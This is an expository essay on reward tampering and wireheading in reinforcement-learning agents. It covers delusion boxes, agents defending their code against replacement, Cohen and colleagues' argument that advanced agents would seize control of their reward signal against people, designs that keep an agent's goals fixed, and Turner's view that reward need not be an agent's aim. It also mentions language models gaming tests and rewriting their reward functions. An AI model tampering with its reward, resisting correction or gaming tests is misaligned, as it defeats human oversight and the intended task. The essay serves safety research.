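The goal-seeking agent receives no reward signal, but it still uses the delusion box. Ring and Orseau define its goal in terms of observations, so a robot of this kind might have the goal of seeing a clean floor, which the box can satisfy with a picture. These agents use the box because their utility depends on their inputs, and reward is only one kind of input. To avoid this, a robot would need a utility function that refers to the floor itself, as some designs against wireheading attempt. The reinforcement-learning agent has one advantage over the other two agents that use the box. It has to falsify only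 its reward and can still receive accurate information about everything else, whereas the other two replace their observations and lose that information.

Ring and Orseau also calculate how sure the reinforcement-learning agent must be that the box exists before it uses it. Let P be the agent's probability that the box exists, and let r be the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects without using the box.

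- If the agent uses the box, it earns 1 if the box exists and at worst 0 if it does not, so its expected reward is at least P.
- If the agent leaves the box alone, it earns r if the box exists and at best 1 if it does not. Its expected reward is at most P × r + (1 − P) × 1, which equals 1 − P(1 − r).

Using the box is certainly better once P is greater than 1 − P(1 − r), which rearranges to

P > 1/(2 − r)

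The agent therefore starts using the box by the time P passes this bound. The bound is 0.50 for r = 0, 0.67 for r = 0.5 and 0.91 for r = 0.9. A hard-working dust robot that finds the floor clean in eight of every ten steps has r = 0.8, so its bound is 0.83.

The agent may well switch earlier, because the calculation compares the worst case for using the box with the best case for leaving it alone. If the robot expects to earn r whether or not a box exists, it will switch as soon as P exceeds r. If honest work already earns the maximum reward, the bound is 1, which no probability can exceed, so the calculation gives the agent no reason to use the box. This is the case from the first dust-sensor table, where a signal-valuing robot was indifferent between cleaning and covering the sensor.

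Ring and Orseau make the substantial assumption that the agent has already explored enough for P to be as high as it needs to be. Aslanides reports two theorems that count against this. Agents like AIXI can settle on a policy too early, because they no longer expect further exploration to increase their total reward. Their initial weights can also make them keep to almost any policy, for example by favouring environments in which any departure from it ends all reward. A robot with such weights might clean floors for ever and never try the box, so it would seem to its owner to be working as intended even though it values only the signal.

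### Reward and survival

The delusion box makes reward easy to get, so an agent that has one mainly needs to keep it. Ring and Orseau study this by letting the environment read and rewrite the agent's code. They compare the reinforcement-learning agent with a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step at which its code is still the original and 0 at every other step. They argue that the two behave identically under the following conditions:

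- The environment can replace the agent's code only with that of a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and sets the box to output a reward of 0.
- The box can falsify the reward while passing on all other information, including what the true reward would have been.
- The agents are optimal and already know their environment.

As long as its code is intact, an optimal reward learner sets the box to output 1. If its code has changed, the simpleton acts instead and the reward is 0. So at every step the reward is 1 exactly when the code is intact. The two agents have the same utility at every step and look equally far ahead, so they make the same choices. Ring and Orseau offer this as an argument about a special case, not a theorem. They find it reasonable to expect that an agent that has to learn its environment would come to behave the same way.

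This undermines the claim that such an agent's behaviour reveals a preference for reward. An observer would see it defend its code against every threat but never work for reward, because the box supplies it. A utility function that counts steps survived would fit its choices as well as one that counts rewards. Ring and Orseau wrote the agent's utility function, which is how we know that it values reward and wants to survive only as a means. A behaviourist could correctly reply that within this environment there is no difference to find between valuing reward and valuing survival.

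Suppose the engineers reprogram the simpleton to set the box to output 1. The survival agent still resists replacement, but the reward learner is now indifferent to it, because its utility function counts the reward whichever program is running.

An example from Wyeth and Hutter can be extended to do the same with risk. A safe action earns a reward of 1, and a dangerous one earns 2 but has a 1/2 chance each time of ending the agent's existence before it collects. Each step counts half as much as the one before, starting at 1/2. Always playing safe is worth 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1, and always taking the risk is worth 2 × (1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …) = 2/3. The reward maximiser therefore plays safe, as a survival agent would. If the chance of termination falls to 1/10, taking the risk is worth about 1.64, so the reward maximiser takes it while the survival agent still plays safe. Wyeth and Hutter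 also mention earlier work on agents whose rewards are all negative. If death counts as a reward of 0 from then on, it is their best available outcome, so they behave suicidally.

### Two explanations of the same rewards

Ring and Orseau do not explain why an agent would come to suspect that it could control its own reward. A later paper, *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021), gives a reason in the case of AIXI. AIXI considers every computable hypothesis, including that its reward depends on which key someone presses on a certain computer. If that is how the engineers deliver the reward, the hypothesis is true and will probably come to dominate AIXI's beliefs. AIXI would then look for a policy that secures control of the key. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter call this "just the correct way for a reward maximizer to behave".

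Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, extend the argument to advanced agents in general. Michael Cohen explains it with a thought experiment in an interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that correctly reports how good the world is. A camera films the box, and a computer reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. Two models fit everything the agent has experienced:

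- On the distal model, the reward equals the number that the box displays.
- On the proximal model, the reward equals the number that the camera sees.

As long as nothing comes between the box and the camera, the number on the box matches the number the camera sees, so past rewards fit both models equally well. The agent can test the models by holding a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. Its reward will match the paper, which refutes the distal model. No observation could refute the proximal model, because the agent gets all its evidence about reward through the camera. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes a version in which an agent earns reward when its camera detects a human smile, and glues a photograph of a smiling person to the camera.

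For the dust robot, the distal model (the "floor model") is that reward comes from a clean floor, and the proximal model (the "sensor model") is that reward comes from the sensor detecting no dust. Covering the sensor for one step tests which model is correct.

Cohen and his co-authors need six assumptions to conclude from the existence of the two models that the agent will seize control of its reward. In the interview, Cohen accepts that each assumption can fail.

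| Assumption | Step it supports | Where it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent is at least as good as a person at thinking of hypotheses about its environment | It considers both models | Narrow tasks that a fixed routine handles well |
| 2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It tests the models if a test is worth the cost | Agents designed to assume the worst about untried actions |
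| 3. It has no large initial bias against the sensor model | The sensor model is plausible enough to be worth testing | An agent that has only ever played chess |
| 4. Testing is cheap | It carries out the test, which refutes the floor model | Agents that count only the next few rewards |
| 5. An agent with enough possible actions can probably achieve anything that no theoretical argument rules out | Some plan gives it lasting control of the signal | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until its rewards end |
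| 6. An advanced agent can beat a weaker one in any game that it is possible to win | People cannot stop the plan | Agents not much more capable than people |

Assumptions 5 and 6 explain why Cohen and his co-authors consider such agents dangerous. An agent that wants its reward to stay at the maximum for ever can always use more energy to protect the signal, even against an unlikely comet strike. People need that energy to grow food. Whether the agent acts on the signal at all depends on assumptions 1 to 4.

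A calculation for the dust robot shows how assumptions 3 and 4 interact. Suppose that cleaning earns 0.8 per step, that a covered sensor earns 1 per step if the sensor model is right and 0 if the floor model is, and that the robot can remove the cover without losing any reward. If it covers the sensor for one step and the floor model is right, it loses 0.8. If the sensor model is right, it gains 0.2 on that step and on every later one. With N steps to go, the test is worthwhile if the odds in favour of the sensor model are better than 0.8 to 0.2N, or 4 to N. The robot should therefore test if it gives the sensor model a probability above about 44% with five steps left, or about 0.4% with a thousand.

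An agent that plans far ahead will therefore test even a hypothesis it finds unlikely, but a strong enough bias against the hypothesis can still prevent the test. Under AIXI's weights, odds of 4 to 1,000 correspond to a sensor model that takes about eight more bits to write down than the floor model, and each doubling of N makes up for one more bit. If the difference were 20 bits, the robot would need more than four million steps ahead of it for the test to be worthwhile. Cohen's example is a chess program, for which "I get reward when I win" is much simpler than a model containing the Earth, a computer and a simulated game. Cohen expects the difference to be small for agents that do economically useful work, because they have to understand cameras and computers anyway. This is a plausible judgement about future systems, but it does not follow from the mathematics.

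The interviewers asked whether engineers could teach the agent the difference by covering the sensor themselves during training and telling it that those rewards do not count. Cohen answered that the engineers would need a signal, such as a button, to tell it this. The agent can then adopt the model that reward is whatever the sensor shows when nobody is pressing the button, which also fits the new evidence. Additions like this make the sensor model longer, and Cohen thinks it is worth investigating whether engineers could make it so long that an agent would never consider it.

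### Knowing about reward and wanting it

A robot that has tested its sensor knows what produces its reward, but this doesn't imply that it wants the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* uses the analogy of a bear cub that behaves well while a trainer rewards it with fish for doing tricks. When it is a full-grown grizzly, it realises that it can simply take the fish. Similarly, an AI system that understands how its training works may notice that each of its past successes involved a high value in a certain memory location, and conclude that it need only write to that location. The paper calls this the uniquely rational solution for an agent that takes reward maximisation seriously. But the bear wanted fish before anyone trained it, so the analogy shows what an agent that already wants the reward will do when it becomes strong enough. It doesn't show whether training produces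 an agent that wants the reward.

In an online exchange with Cohen, a critic gave the example of a monk who knows that narcotics would feel more rewarding than any meditation and can work out exactly how they would act, but refuses them because they would change what he cares about. The interviewers raised a related worry, citing Alex Turner's thesis that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim. By analogy, if a breeder breeds only from the best-behaved of ten dogs, its descendants may behave very well without any dog ever having received a treat.

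One of Cohen's replies appeals to tasks in which an agent must discover its goal as it goes along. For example, an agent might play a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to use the first few rounds of each game to find out what raises the score, and then do that. Cohen argues that such an agent is deliberately pursuing the score, and finds it hard to believe that an agent could earn far more reward than any person, in all kinds of settings, without trying to.

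Cohen answers the objection that the agent might pursue the score only as a means to something else by saying that the further motive does not matter. Even if we don't know why a wanted man is trying to enter the White House, we can predict a good deal about what will happen to him. Similarly, we can work out the consequences of an agent trying to maximise its reward whether it values reward terminally or instrumentally. This is a fair defence of the prediction, since a robot that covers its sensor to stop its owner scrapping it has still covered its sensor. It is less help in deciding what the agent cares about, which Cohen deliberately leaves open.

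Even the prediction is justified only if the motive supports pursuing the signal by any available means. Another participant in the exchange pointed out that someone who plays video games for high scores usually does not want to get them by cheating. A player who enjoys being good at the game will closely study what raises the score, as Cohen describes, but will not edit the file that stores it.

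Cohen replies that the disagreement over such cases is partly verbal. When he describes a chess program as believing that reward comes from winning, and a critic says that it simply wants to win, he thinks they mean the same thing. In the interview he says he prefers his own wording because it draws attention to the large initial bias an agent would need in order to ignore the other hypothesis.

The translation between "it wants a clean floor" and "it believes that reward comes from a clean floor" works only until the agent runs the test. A robot that has covered its sensor and received a reward of 1 can no longer believe that reward comes from a clean floor. If it then removes the cover and goes back to cleaning, it can still be described as wanting a clean floor, but not as holding that belief. Assumptions 1 to 4 lead to a conclusion about what an advanced agent will believe. Predicting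 that it will leave the cover on also requires the assumption that its goal is whatever produces reward. That assumption is true of AIXI by definition, but it needs evidence for a trained system.

Cohen argues that training will tend to produce such a goal. A policy that passes up available reward scores worse than one that takes it, so a better training algorithm will discard it sooner. The interviewers objected that evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet most people do not aim to do so. Cohen replied that evolution is slow and acts only on actual lives, so it has had no time to adapt us to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world can also test policies in imagined situations, including ones in which the sensor is easy to cover. This reply is weaker if engineers prevent tampering throughout training, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*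 expects them to, and do not use imagined cases in which tampering increases reward. A robot that would refuse to cover its sensor would then score as well as one that would cover it if it could.

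## The view that a rational agent can value what the signal measures

A rational agent judges its options by the utility function it has when it chooses, so a robot that values clean floors gains nothing by covering its dust sensor. Since 2011, researchers have proposed several designs for such agents. Each has to ensure that the utility function is about the floor and that the agent can tell whether the floor is clean.

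### Judging plans by the present utility function

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains the idea with a box that issues rewards. An agent that aims for high output from the box has a reason to break into it. Suppose instead that the agent predicts the outcome of each plan and uses the box to score each prediction before acting. A plan to break into the box then gets a low score, because it leaves the work undone.

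The same holds for the cleaning robot in a dusty house, where ten steps of work yield eight clean steps. Suppose the robot could also rewrite its utility function to return 1 at every step, whatever the floor is like. The new function would give this plan a score of 10, but the robot has to decide with the old one, which gives the rewrite 0 and cleaning 8.

Daniel Dewey described such an agent in 2011 and called it an observation-utility maximiser. It takes the action a with the highest value of

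Σ P(h | a) · U(h)

where h is a possible history of actions and observations, P(h | a) is its probability if the agent takes a, and U is a function in the agent's program. A reward maximiser uses the sum of the rewards recorded in h in place of U(h).

Hibbard (2011) proves in *Model-based Utility Functions* that a maximiser will not rewrite its own utility function. The agent already follows the policy that scores highest by its present function, so no rewrite could lead to actions that score higher. The proof assumes that the agent discounts the future at a constant rate, that the environment cannot read or alter its program, and that it modifies itself only for a strict improvement. The proof applies to any utility function, so a robot that values the signal will keep that goal, just as a robot that values clean floors will keep its goal.

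Designers often cannot write U down, so Dewey also proposed a value learner, which has probabilities over many candidate utility functions and updates them as evidence comes in. It maximises

Σ P(h | a) · Σ P(U | h) · U(h)

where the inner sum runs over the candidates. The post *Value learners and wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to its owner, who is equally likely to be at home or at work. If the drone judges by its present mixture of goals, each destination is worth 1/2, and paying a small cost to find out where the owner is looks like a waste. If it judges each future by the goals it would have in that future, finding out is worth 1 minus the cost. This does not conflict with judging by the present utility function, because the inner sum is itself a fixed function of h. In effect, the drone has always wanted to take the sandwich wherever the evidence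 points. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove a more general result: under broad conditions, an agent that is unsure of its values gains expected utility by pausing to refine them.

Dewey's designs remove the reason to seize a reward button, but other forms of tampering remain. If a value learner takes its goals from people, it may prefer people who are easy to satisfy. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a drug that makes people care only about taking it. Such an agent could have a motive to hand it out. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when an agent has a motive to influence the values it learns, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has none. Approximation can also give an agent a motive to modify itself. According to *Value learners and wireheading*, an agent that looks only N steps ahead will want to make itself look N −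 1 steps ahead at the next step, then N − 2, so that its later choices serve the period it cares about now.

A function of observations can also reward false observations, as it did when Ring and Orseau gave their goal-seeking agent a delusion box. Dewey's histories include actions, so U could in principle assign a lower value to every history in which the robot covers its sensor. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that if a fixed policy reliably does the task, some function rewards only histories in which the agent followed that policy. But designers who could write that function could usually program the policy directly, without needing the agent to search for one.

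### Utility over a model of the world

Hibbard introduces his own proposal with the example of his dogs. He cannot see or hear them, but he believes that they are resting in the kitchen and are therefore reasonably happy. He cares about the dogs as represented in his mental model of the house, which he inferred from earlier observations. When he watches a film, he updates his model of a make-believe world but does not change his beliefs about the dogs.

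An agent of Hibbard's design explores first and finds the model q that best explains its history, with a preference for short models. It then searches the model for something that matches a description from its designers, such as "the floor of this house". Finally it computes the utility of its history h as

u(h) = Σ P(z | h, q) · u(h, z)

where z is a possible sequence of states inside the model. If a clean floor is worth 1 and a dirty one 0, a robot that is 90% sure the floor is clean assigns its situation a utility of 0.9.

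Hibbard works through two small examples in which the agent can replace its observations with anything it likes. One of them translates easily into cleaning. Dust falls in one of two rooms, and every four steps chance picks the room afresh. The robot earns a utility of 1 for each step at which it has chosen the right room one step ahead. If it watches where the dust falls, it is right on three steps in four and has to guess on the other:

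3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.875

If the robot feeds itself false pictures, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. The pictures leave the dust where it is and make it harder to find, so the robot does not use them.

This reason for honest observation applies only if the world is partly random. In a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model can predict everything without looking, so it loses nothing by falsifying its own observations. Hibbard acknowledges that two examples do not prove that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion.

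A utility function over states of the world can still value the signal, because the sensor is part of the world. An appendix to *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* describes such a function, which equals the reward the agent observes. An agent with this function tampers with its sensor. The appendix also proves that the agent doesn't value tampering in itself if its utility function ignores the condition of the sensor. A robot in Hibbard's framework could therefore value either the floor or the sensor reading, depending on which description its designers supply.

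The description also has to pick out the right thing. Hibbard accepts that it may match nothing in the learned model, or several things at once. Demski and Garrabrant warn that object recognition that is only decent could lead back to wireheading, since a robot that recognises floors by their appearance might accept a photograph of one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose new model of the world contains different kinds of things from its old one. If its utility function refers to temperature and the new model contains only moving atoms, the agent cannot evaluate anything until it translates the function. A robot that came to model its house as particles would need a similar translation for "dust" and "floor". People seem to manage this, and Demski and Garrabrant suggest that they do so because human values refer to high-level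 things such as tables and chairs, and so still apply when physicists revise their account of what those things are made of.

Everitt and colleagues imagine a model that represents 90% confidence in one state over another as (0.9, 0.1), and a later version that represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A utility function that takes these numbers directly as input would reverse the agent's preferences, even though only the notation had changed.

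### Reward as evidence about value

Value reinforcement learning, which Tom Everitt and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2016, tries to spare designers the work of describing the goal. The agent still receives a reward signal, but treats it as evidence about an unknown utility function. It has two sets of beliefs. B covers which state s an action leads to and which reward r the agent will observe there, and C covers which utility function u is the true one. On receiving r in state s, the agent discards every candidate that assigns s a different number. The value of an action is

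V(a) = Σ B(s | a) · B(r | s) · C(u | s, r) · u(s)

On its own, this formula for V(a) reduces to expected reward, because after a reward of r, the only candidates left are those that assign r to the current state, so their average is r. A robot using this formula could cover its sensor, receive a reward of 1 and conclude that its owner had wanted a dirty floor.

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the problem with a chess program that is uncertain whether it should win. It assigns probability 2/3 to losing being worth −1 and 1/3 to losing being worth 1, while a neutral position is certainly worth 0. If it loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1, all the evidence will indicate that losing was good, so the formula gives this plan the maximum value of 1.

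Their remedy restricts the agent to actions that satisfy

B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s the action might lead to. The reward that the agent expects to observe must match what it expects the true utility to be. The plan of losing with a fixed sensor fails this test, because B gives a reward of 1 a probability of 1 while C gives it only 1/3. Losing with an honest sensor passes, but its value is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the program prefers the neutral position.

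The constraint still lets the agent learn. Everitt and Hutter give the example of looking in a fridge, where deciding to look should not change a person's belief about whether there is milk inside, but seeing the milk should. In a simulation with 20 states and ten candidate utility functions, a plain reward maximiser always went to a state where the signal was stuck at its maximum. The constrained agent chose among permitted actions, and under most settings these actions led only to states with an accurate signal.

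The design removes the incentive to falsify evidence about value, but the proof covers only an agent that acts once and receives one reward. Designers also have to make B and C agree wherever the sensor is honest. In the simulation, they could do this using two well-chosen states where they knew the sensor was honest. The candidate "utility is whatever the sensor shows" is a harder problem, because it fits every possible reward, whether or not someone has tampered with the sensor. It resembles the sensor model that Cohen and colleagues expect an advanced agent to find, except that it is a hypothesis about what is valuable. Everitt and Hutter suggest that such candidates might start with too little weight to matter. If they start with more, the agent can satisfy the constraint and still want the signal.

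### Keeping the current reward function

Everitt and colleagues later separated two ways of tampering. An agent can change the program that computes its reward, or it can leave the program alone and feed it false inputs, as the robot does when it covers its sensor. They analyse both with causal influence diagrams, which show by arrows what affects what. In simplified form, the diagram for an agent that can alter its reward function contains two paths:

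- action → state of the world → reward
- action → reward function → reward

An agent can have an instrumental reason to influence something if and only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's action to its reward. For an ordinary reinforcement learner, the reward function lies on such a path, so the learner may have a reason to change it.

Current-reward-function optimisation, an idea that Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-modifying programs, removes that path. Let S be the state at each step and Θ the reward function in force. At step k, an ordinary learner maximises

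R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

whereas the new design maximises

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

The agent scores every future state by its current reward function, so a more generous function later adds nothing to the total. A later function can still matter indirectly, because it will change what the agent does.

Everitt and colleagues show the consequences in a grid where an agent pushes diamonds and rocks into a goal area. One tile sets the reward for each diamond and another sets the reward for each rock. Each reward is either 1 or −1, and the agent flips it by stepping on its tile. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. A user on another tile will correct the mistake if the agent visits. An optimal agent of each kind behaves as follows.

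| How the agent evaluates the future | What it does |
|---|---|
| By the reward it will actually receive | Sets both numbers to 1, then collects diamonds and rocks |
| By its current function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| By its current function, planning as if that function would stay in force | Lets the user correct it, and collects diamonds |
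| By the function the user intends, with the correction as evidence | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
| By the function the user would have set had the agent followed a fixed safe policy | Predicts the correction, and collects diamonds |

The agent in the second row is not interested in the signal itself and rationally defends its goal, but that goal is rocks. An agent can therefore be indifferent to reward without valuing what its designers meant the reward to measure. The agent in the third row accepts correction because it ignores how correction will affect its later behaviour. For the same reason, it will not protect a good function from accidents.

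The last two agents learn what the user wants in ways that they have no incentive to bias. They may still seek the information by unwelcome means, such as forcefully interrogating the user. *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*, by Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, studies the general case of an agent that learns its reward function while optimising it.

These results depend on what the diagram leaves out. If other people can see the agent's reward function, for example, the agent may want to change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

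Keeping the current function also does not protect its inputs. In another version of the grid, the agent sees only four tiles and can add fake diamonds to its view. If the function counts diamonds in view, the agent will fill its view with fakes and go to the goal area. To address this, Everitt and colleagues use Hibbard's idea and apply the reward function to the agent's beliefs. An agent that knows it has added a fake diamond does not believe that it has found a real one. The combined design removes the incentives to tamper with the function and its inputs if the beliefs track the diamonds, the function reads those beliefs correctly, and the assumptions behind the diagrams hold. The designers still have to choose a function that rewards the right thing.

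### Rewards that the agent does not perceive

An agent may value parts of the world that it never observes. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the example of Alice, who lives in Dominica and donates money to prevent malaria in Africa. She may never see the result. Ordinary reinforcement learning cannot describe her directly, because it assumes that an agent perceives its reward at every step.

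One could replace the true reward at each step with its expected value, given everything the agent has observed. Kosoy notes that this leaves every policy's expected utility unchanged, because a Bayesian agent expects its estimates to be right on average. It also gives a robot no reason to deceive itself, because if the robot knows that its sensor is covered, a reading of "no dust" does not raise its estimate of how clean the floor is.

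The replacement does distort Bayesian regret, a standard measure of how well an agent learns. Regret is the expected utility an agent would have obtained if it had known the true environment from the start, minus the expected utility it actually obtains. Suppose a robot uses one of two liquids to wash a floor it cannot see. One liquid cleans the floor, earning a true reward of 1 per step, and the other does nothing. The robot gets no evidence about which is which, so it expects 1/2 per step, while an informed robot would earn 1. Its regret is therefore 1/2 per step. After the replacement, the informed robot still picks the right liquid but has to score the result by the uninformed robot's estimate, which is 1/2. The regret falls to 0, even though the uninformed robot still doesn't know which liquid cleans the floor.

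With the true reward restored, no algorithm can solve this problem, because nothing the robot can do will reveal which liquid works. Kosoy therefore considers rewards that depend only on differences an agent could detect by some course of action. She proves that for any such reward function, under mild mathematical conditions, there is an experiment that gives an unbiased estimate of the current reward. Running the experiment may reduce the reward. In one of her examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to look at them ruins them. The agent has to keep the shutter closed most of the time and value paperclips it cannot see.

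This approach rules out some goals that seem coherent. A bodyguard robot might step in front of a bullet so that the person it protects will live. In the simplest version of Kosoy's framework, all situations after the robot's destruction have the same fixed value, so the robot cannot prefer being destroyed while saving the person to being destroyed without saving them. Kosoy discusses ways to allow such preferences, but they weaken the guarantees about learning or rely on an outside adviser.

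### Desiring things and desiring satisfaction

Philosophers have long disputed whether people want things or only the satisfaction of getting them. Psychological hedonists hold that people ultimately desire only pleasure and the avoidance of pain. In the eighteenth century, the English bishop Joseph Butler objected that pleasure depends on desires for other things. Eating food pleases us and swallowing a stone does not, because we have an appetite for food. Butler argued that if the appetite has to exist before the pleasure can, its object must be the food and not the pleasure.

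Sober (1992) replies that Butler's premises are about what people want, whereas hedonism is about why they want it. A hedonist can agree that people desire food, and even that they could not enjoy eating otherwise, and still maintain that they desire food because they desire pleasure. Similarly, a robot could want clean floors as a means to reward. Tilley (2018), in *Butler's Stone*, rejects two possible answers to Sober but uses Butler's argument to block an inference that persuades many people that we intrinsically desire only pleasure. One such inference is that since getting what we want pleases us, pleasure must be what we wanted. Butler offers another explanation, which is that we are pleased because we got something we already wanted. Likewise, a robot that receives a reward whenever the floor is clean need not have wanted the reward.

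In 1974, Robert Nozick asked whether we would enter a machine that gave us the most pleasant experiences possible while cutting us off from the real world. Everitt and Hutter observe that a reward maximiser would enter, but an agent with a utility function over the world would not. Many people say they would refuse, which suggests that they value more than their own experiences. A hedonist can answer that people refuse in order to avoid the pain they feel now at the thought of abandoning their families for a machine. People may also refuse because they doubt that the machine would work. Lemos (2004), in *Psychological hedonism, evolutionary biology, and the experience machine*, reports that Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson think none of the traditional philosophical arguments against psychological hedonism are good, and offer an evolutionary one instead.

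A refusal is therefore weak evidence of someone's ultimate motive. Similarly, a robot that leaves its sensor uncovered may only be avoiding a penalty it expects for covering it. Nozick's case is more useful as a test of what rationality requires. A woman who values her friends' company, and knows that the machine would supply only the appearance of it, makes no error of reasoning by staying out, and neither does a man who enters because he values only how his life feels.

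## The view that reward shapes an agent without becoming its aim

All the designs that protect an agent's goal start with a utility function that somebody wrote, or with written beliefs about one. Most trained systems start with neither. Their designers supply a reward function and a learning algorithm, and any aims the system has come from training. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner argues from what reward does to a policy during training that reward is unlikely to be the system's main aim.

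### The policy-gradient update

Policy-gradient methods are a family of learning algorithms that includes REINFORCE (1992) and PPO, a refinement that developers have often used on language models. As Sam Ringer describes in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), the policy completes a batch of runs, called episodes, and the algorithm then scores the actions and adjusts the policy's parameters.

In REINFORCE, the adjustment after a single action a in situation s is

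θ ← θ + α · r · ∇ log π(a | s)

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gave to the action, and α for a step size. The last factor is the direction in which a change to θ raises that probability fastest. The reward r only determines how far the parameters move, or, if it is negative, that they move the other way.

Suppose a cleaning robot has a single parameter θ, and cleans with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise idles. Each cleaning earns a reward of 1 and raises θ by the step size times the reward times 1 − p. Idling earns 0 and leaves θ unchanged. If θ starts at 0, the robot cleans half the time. With a step size of 1, the first cleaning moves θ to 0.5 and p to 0.62. After four cleanings, θ is 1.41 and p is 0.80. The robot's whole policy is now this value of θ, which is not an estimate of reward, and the robot has no access to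 the sensor reading. A behaviourist would still say that it is acquiring a preference for cleaning.

A large neural network might well represent reward, but the update rule works whether or not it does. The rule also has no term for the reward that an untried action would have earned. Suppose we add covering the dust sensor as a third option and give each action its own parameter. If the robot already cleans most of the time, each rewarded cleaning makes it slightly less likely to cover the sensor, even if covering it would have earned more.

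Averaged over many episodes, the updates push the policy towards higher expected reward, so the algorithm can be said to optimise reward, but this doesn't settle whether the policy does. Ringer illustrates this by imagining a conscious policy. It would wake up with no memories, act for a while, fall unconscious and wake up again slightly altered, without ever encountering a reward.

Ringer concludes that a model will not learn the goal of getting more reward, because it never sees any. This goes too far, since a model could aim at a reward it never receives, provided it can represent one. In Kosoy's example, Alice likewise wants to prevent malaria that she will never observe. The update rule shows only that training does not guarantee such an aim.

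### Turner's three claims

Turner's essay announced two claims, and he later separated out a third that runs through it:

- Reward is not the aim of a trained agent by definition.
- In realistic settings, reward functions do not represent goals.
- Systems trained by reinforcement learning will not mainly pursue their reward signal.

*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* narrows Turner's thesis to roughly the claim that training by current methods does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise the reward function, which follows from the update rule. It adds that the researchers themselves are trying to build such a system, so if one method fails to produce it, they may try another.

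The second claim is that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent", in Turner's phrase, whereas a utility function measures how good outcomes are. In reward shaping, for example, designers might give a robot a small reward for driving towards dust, although nobody values the driving. But engineers can build an agent that scores its plans with a reward function, as Everitt and colleagues do, and that function does represent a goal. The claim holds for systems in which reward only adjusts parameters.

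The third claim is a prediction, which Turner supports by explaining which thoughts reward strengthens. In his example, someone eats pizza with friends, and the taste triggers reward in the brain. This makes the thoughts that led to eating the pizza more likely in similar situations, such as the thought that seeing friends will be fun, that the pizza shop is nearby, or that they should eat the slice in front of them when hungry. None of these thoughts is about reward. If the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would have strengthened that thought and made them a little more like someone who cares about reward for its own sake. Turner thinks the first case is more typical. He asks why people expect a robot that earns reward in a blue room to start thinking about reward when they don't expect it to start thinking about blue walls.

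Suppose a robot has learned to put rubbish in a bin because a person pressed a reward button each time it did so. The robot discovers what the button does and considers pressing it. Doing so would make it more inclined to press the button again, and less rubbish would reach the bin. If the robot cares about getting rubbish into the bin, it has a reason not to press the button. This reasoning applies the earlier argument from the present utility function to a goal that training produced.

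Turner also answers two arguments for the opposite forecast. One is that training selects policies with high reward. He replies that training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as it selects for reward.

The other argument appeals to theorems guaranteeing that certain algorithms find the policy with the highest reward. Value iteration, for example, keeps a table with an estimate for every state. It repeatedly replaces each estimate with the highest total that any action offers, adding the immediate reward to the discounted estimate for the next state. With a discount rate of 0.9, a reward of 100 that is twenty steps away counts for about 12, so an agent that can have only one of them will pass up a nearby reward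 of 10 to pursue it. Turner remarks that an algorithm with this guarantee could lead an agent that uses it to cross the world to take a drug. Real agents do not try everything, and a robot that did would soon destroy itself, so the guarantee does not hold for them.

Turner's forecast depends on the robot not pressing the button early in training. If it happens to do so, the update will make it press more, so he advises designers to keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee the effect. Nothing kept the bucket out of reach of the agents in the tomato garden. He also expects advanced agents to have some weaker desires about reward, as people do. Since 2023, a note at the top of the essay has limited its scope to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world.

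### Turner's later restatement

Language models have since become known for "reward hacking", such as writing a program that returns the expected answers to its tests without doing the calculation. Many readers took this as evidence against Turner. He replied in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* that the term covers both gaming a specification, as when a model fakes its way through tests, and optimising reward, where a model chooses an action because of the reward it will produce. A model could optimise reward by tampering with the reward function or by searching for the output that a particular scoring model rates highest. Turner thinks that nearly everything observed so far is specification gaming, and notes that in one tampering experiment a model very rarely rewrote its own reward function.

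A model's stated reasons do not conclusively show whether it cares about reward. A model that writes "To get higher reward, I should do X" may be speaking loosely about doing well, or repeating a phrase it picked up from texts about AI. It may also care about reward, as a means or as an end.

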